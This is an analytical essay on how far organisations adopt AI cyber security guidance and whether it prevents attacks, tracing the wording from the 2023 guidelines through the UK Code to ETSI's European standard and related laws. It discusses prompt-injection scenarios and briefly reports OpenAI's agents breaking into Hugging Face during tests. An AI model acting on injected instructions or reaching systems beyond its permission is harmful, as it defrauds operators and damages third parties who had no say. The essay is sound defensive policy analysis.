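Auditors can read an organisation's records instead of relying on what managers say. GAO's *AI Risk Assessments*, a December 2024 audit, compared official assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, with six activities that GAO considers the foundation of a good assessment. None fully covered all six. All of them identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

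These were serious omissions, since an agency that hasn't estimated its risks can't sensibly choose between safeguards. But the assessments were due in January 2024, about two months after the 2023 guidelines and before the deployment guidance. Like the British survey from the same month, the audit describes practice when the guidance was only beginning to appear.

GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cyber security is more recent, but it didn't audit whether federal agencies had followed the joint guidance. One of its 16 policy options is to improve how organisations apply fundamental cyber security practices, which implies that many apply them poorly but doesn't show how many.

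The experts GAO consulted also complained that frameworks were outdated and regulation was fragmented. If they are right, an organisation could follow a framework and still have security gaps, so some of what looks like poor uptake may be due to flaws in the guidance.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) makes a similar argument about government staff who use AI tools without approval. In 2023, the UK's Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many were already using them. Salahuddin and colleagues compared five widely used governance frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and found that none dealt with unapproved use in enough practical detail for public bodies. They analysed documents and earlier research, so the study gives reason to expect poor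 practice in government but does not measure it. They plan to test their conclusions with interviews and case studies.

### Does following the guidance prevent attacks?

Effectiveness is the hardest level to measure because it means finding out whether organisations that follow a whole set of guidelines suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organisations that don't. Tests like those of prompt injection filters show only how a single safeguard performs in a laboratory.

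Comparing breach rates between organisations can be a misleading way to judge whether security measures work. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, 93% of large British businesses had network firewalls and 90% required two-factor logins for at least some uses, compared with 74% and 47% of businesses overall. But 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses are more attractive targets, and DSIT notes that smaller ones may be worse at noticing attacks.

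The same problem would affect any comparison for AI. A shop that starts logging its AI assistant's inputs, as the agencies advise, may then discover its first prompt injection. Its recorded attacks would rise because its security had improved. That attack would also be hard to find in the breaches survey, whose list of attack types has no category for attacks on AI systems.

An organisation can also follow a good process and still produce an insecure system. Participants in the 2025 summit that Hamer and colleagues describe made this point about software suppliers' security attestations, comparing a secure process to a clean kitchen that can still produce dangerous food.

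In a fairer test, researchers would take a group of similar businesses, help a randomly chosen half apply the guidance, and then attack every business's assistant with the same prompt injections. Because the researchers would launch the attacks themselves, the results wouldn't depend on how well businesses notice attacks. If the attacks worked on 30% of the businesses without help and 20% of those with it, the researchers would need about 290 businesses in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total is less than a third of the number that Ipsos questioned for the breaches survey, though recruiting businesses for simulated attacks would be harder than recruiting them for a telephone survey.

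## What turns voluntary advice into practice?

Companies can ignore the 2023 guidelines, even if a trial shows that they work, because the agencies can't fine anyone for disregarding them. British officials and a European standards body have since rewritten the advice in firmer language. Separately, legislators have made some AI security measures compulsory for some companies.

### From "you" to "shall"

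CISA described the contents of the 2023 guidelines as "suggestions and mitigations". The UK NCSC and CISA worded most of the recommendations as descriptions of what a careful developer does. For example, "you compute and share cryptographic hashes and/or signatures" of model files and datasets.

In May 2024, DSIT published a draft code of practice based on the guidelines and asked for comments. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains the resulting changes. In the draft, hashes were one item in a list of things for developers to document. Some respondents wanted the code to emphasise releasing the hashes, so that other people could verify a component. DSIT gave hashes their own provision and changed "should" to "shall". The UK government published the final text, the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025.

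DSIT (2025) announced the same day that it would submit the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as the basis for a global standard. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in April. In December it adopted a revised version, under the same title, as a European standard.

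| Date | Document | Wording on hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | "you compute and share" hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends |
| May 2024 | Draft UK Code | Developers "should" include hashes or signatures in their documentation |
| Jan 2025 | UK Code, provision 8.1.2 | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components they make available to others |
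| Apr 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Under the same principle, "Document data, models and prompts" |
| Dec 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223, provision 5.2.4-1.2 | The same sentence as in the UK Code |

The wording is identical in the Code and the European standard, so the specification published between them almost certainly has it too.

The final recommendation is firmer but narrower, and no longer mentions datasets, signatures or timing. The loss of signatures matters most, because a hash alone doesn't help if an intruder can replace both the hash and what it verifies. The provision also doesn't help an organization that only rents access to a model.

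DSIT explains that in standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and that anyone who wants to adhere to the Code is expected to meet at least every "shall". Developers who don't claim to adhere to the Code have no obligation to meet them. ETSI uses the same convention and allows "must" in its standards only in quotations.

Of the Code's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 only a "should". Oddly, operators "shall" log what users and the system do, but they only "should" analyse the logs. An operator could therefore log a prompt injection, never read the log, and still comply. The Code also requires testing before deployment but only recommends using independent testers.

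Some wording also became softer. The draft required operators to be able to restore a system to a known good state after an attack. DSIT changed this to a recommendation "to reflect feedback", which it did not describe. DSIT also reported that it had made continuous monitoring of infrastructure a requirement ("shall"), but the published Code and the European standard both use "should".

A "shall" requirement is most useful when someone can check compliance. Provision 2.6 allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, so an assessor can compare a list of its permissions with a list of its tasks. Provision 2.2 says developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. But nobody can currently demonstrate that for a general-purpose agent exposed to prompt injection, and the Code acknowledges elsewhere that AI systems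 will remain riskier even with controls in place.

### What a European standard adds

According to CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, the European standard has a stronger status than the specification because national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies can still ignore the standard, although ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as setting "minimum security requirements" for everyone in the AI supply chain.

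The standard is easier to apply than the specification was. ETSI had listed 21 other publications, including the 2023 guidelines, as necessary for applying the specification. Taken literally, this would have required companies to consult a superseded NIST draft and an OpenAI policy marked "beta". The European standard makes all of these publications optional reading. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* still presents the guidelines as one of the standard's two foundations, but a company can now conform to the standard without reading them. ETSI also has a companion specification for assessing systems against the standard.

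ETSI's standard has no direct link to EU law so far, and its entry in Estonia's catalogue lists no directive or regulation. Conforming to it may help a company comply with the EU AI Act. However, it apparently does not give the company the legal advantage of a "harmonised" European standard, which is that a company following one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

### What is now compulsory

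The main laws that cover AI security apply to a limited set of companies. The EU set new dates for high-risk systems in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main security duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make systems resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance | 2 Dec 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 Aug 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
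| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mostly the largest ones | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Since Aug 2025; the European Commission gained enforcement powers in Aug 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Secure design, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | Reporting from Sept 2026; the rest from Dec 2027, under the timetable adopted in 2024 |
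| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights | Since Jan 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar framework, plus incident reports | Jan 2027 |

The recruitment system in David C's example would count as high-risk. From December 2027, a company that provides one in the EU will have to deal with hidden instructions in CVs. Article 15 includes measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data and against inputs designed to mislead a model.

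The furniture shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk. Article 55 covers the developer of the model behind it, but mainly protects the model, for example from theft. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, and generally not to a service that runs only on a website. The state laws cover only the largest developers. The shop's most relevant duty is therefore the older, more general one to take appropriate measures to protect customers' personal data, which would cover a leak of addresses but not a fraudulent refund.

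In January 2025, the British government also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Its September 2026 AI update listed no bill to impose them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. California's law doesn't require outside auditors, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework.

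### Lessons from ordinary software

In May 2024, 68 software manufacturers signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. They promised to work in good faith over the next year towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords. CISA set no penalty for falling short. Each company chose how to show its progress, which makes the companies hard to compare. It is also hard to know which improvements they would have made without the pledge.

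CISA has more power over US federal civilian agencies. A directive it issued in November 2021 required them to fix every flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by a set date, usually within two weeks for new flaws. In September 2023, CISA reported that agencies fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. The directive probably explains only part of the difference, because the catalogue contains only flaws that attackers already use, and a sensible agency would fix those first without an order.

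Patching is also unusually well suited to a directive, because each entry in the catalogue lists a numbered flaw, an action for agencies to take and a deadline. Weaknesses in language models often have no number or complete fix. A directive on AI would have to cover something else that an inspector can check, such as a register of AI agents and what each may access.

Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme, relies on customers to require it. Central government has done so for certain contracts since 2014, so some suppliers lose business without a certificate. The government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance, but organisations that seek certification are probably more careful in other ways too. Few businesses say they adhere to the scheme. A few respondents to DSIT's consultation proposed certification or government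 purchasing rules for the AI Code, and DSIT replied that it was in discussions with the certification sector.

### How SQL injection became rare

David C offers SQL injection as a less comfortable precedent. Security researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had reduced the risk. He writes that a decade of compromises and data leaks then led to "better defaults and better approaches", and that the flaw is now rare in websites.

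He gives no figures, and even if SQL injection flaws are rare, they haven't disappeared. In 2023, criminals used one in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from many organisations. CISA and the FBI were still urging manufacturers to eliminate such flaws in March 2024.

Defaults protect people who never read guidance. A developer who uses a modern programming framework often gets parameterised queries without asking for them. Nobody can offer an equivalent default for prompt injection, but suppliers could ship agents that can't send email, make payments or delete files until the customer turns those abilities on. The UK NCSC and CISA recommended this kind of design in 2023, when they advised providers to explain riskier capabilities and "require users to opt in to use them".

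David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. The history he describes suggests that breaches eventually change practice, but that is a poor reason to wait, because other people's data leaked for years before the defaults improved.

### Why uptake is slow

DSIT's consultation is the most direct evidence on several of the usual explanations. It received 123 responses, many from trade bodies representing several companies. The respondents chose to take part and were commenting on a draft, so their answers show what organisations expected to find difficult, but not why any organisation later failed to act.

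There is reasonable evidence that cost affects whether organisations follow voluntary advice. Of 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing the Code, and 15% did not. DSIT asked for data, but very few supplied any. DSIT replied that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security, but it gave no estimate either. The UK NCSC and CISA had already conceded in 2023 that secure by design takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. Gekker and colleagues argue that some measures against attacks by foreign states need public investment because individual companies can't justify them commercially.

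A lack of skilled staff is related to cost. Respondents to the consultation often mentioned capacity and capability, and some expected trouble finding experts. A study commissioned by DSIT found that a significant number of British firms already sell services relevant to the Code, but small businesses still have to be able to afford them.

There is also good evidence that people find the advice too general. Asked whether the draft had enough detail, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no, and 23% didn't know. DSIT described this as a majority in favour, which is true only among those who answered yes or no. Even among those who answered yes and explained why, the most common request was for more detail or guidance on implementation.

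DSIT didn't want the Code to be prescriptive, so it refused to add more detail and had the technology company Kainos write a separate implementation guide. Some respondents, by contrast, had complained that the provisions on simulated attacks were too detailed when no internationally agreed framework for such tests existed, and DSIT cut those provisions back. A small business probably needs more instruction than a large AI developer, so a single text is unlikely to satisfy both.

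Unclear responsibility is a problem, though its effect on uptake is unknown. The UK NCSC and CISA warned in 2023 that long supply chains make it hard for users to see who is responsible for security. They wanted providers of AI components to take responsibility for customers further down the chain. The draft Code divided the work among developers, system operators, data controllers and end-users. Of 109 respondents, 62% supported this approach and 29% opposed it, and many on both sides wanted more groups included.

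The final version of the voluntary code treats a shop that adapts a model and runs it on its own website as both a developer and an operator. Under the code, a developer that can't remove a threat has to tell the operator, who has to tell the users. But a shop that relies on a supplier can't make that supplier adopt the code, so it may never receive the warning.

Few consultation respondents volunteered that organisations struggle with too many documents, though the idea is plausible. Of the 32 people who explained their answers to the relevant question, fewer than 15%, or at most four, mentioned confusion about the number of British cyber security codes. Respondents probably knew the codes better than most businesses do, so the consultation may understate the problem.

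Reduced agency capacity is the least supported explanation for why organisations don't follow the advice. According to news reports, CISA lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 staff in 2025, which could leave fewer people to help organisations apply the advice or to check on progress. But the problem predates the cuts and extends beyond the US, since many British businesses using AI lacked specific safeguards in early 2024. CISA also kept publishing AI guidance in 2026. No study has linked its staffing to whether organisations follow its advice.

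### Should the advice stay voluntary?

DSIT defends the voluntary approach partly by citing the consultation, in which 80% of 116 respondents supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard and 11% opposed it. Some opponents wanted compulsory rules immediately. Many supporters were, or represented, organisations that would have to obey such rules, so their preference is weak evidence about what would work best.

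A better argument is that the technology changes faster than the law. The January 2025 Code doesn't contain the word "agent", although agents became a main concern of the agencies within 16 months. DSIT also deleted one draft provision so that the Code would stay relevant as the technology changed. A regulator would find it harder to change a law in this way.

Compulsory rules can also keep poor measures in use. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords regularly, often because a security standard required it. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 because people tend to respond by choosing weaker passwords. If a law had required prompt injection filters in 2024, it might have had a similar result. Companies would have had to buy the kind of products that Nasr and colleagues broke a year later, and some might have given their AI assistants more access because they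 felt protected.

One reply is that a rule can require a result and leave the method open. Provision 2.6 on permissions applies to an agent that makes payments as well as to the chatbots of 2024, even though it doesn't mention agents. Article 15 of the AI Act is similarly general. But companies then need technical standards to know what counts as compliance. Delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed Article 15 by 16 months for uses such as recruitment. It will apply to those uses three and a half years after the EU adopted it, whereas the voluntary advice became a European standard about two years after it was first published.

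Supporters of compulsory rules can also point to two problems that voluntary advice does little to solve. One company's neglect can harm another, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests. A careful supplier may also lose customers to a cheaper one if buyers can't tell which product is more secure.

Legislators can make some of the Code's measures compulsory and leave others voluntary. Logging, limits on permissions and a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities are long-established measures that an inspector can check, and they are unlikely to become harmful as models change. The case for making them compulsory is fairly strong, at least for AI systems that can move money or reach sensitive data. Defences that depend on a model recognising an attack are still changing too quickly for the law to require a particular one.
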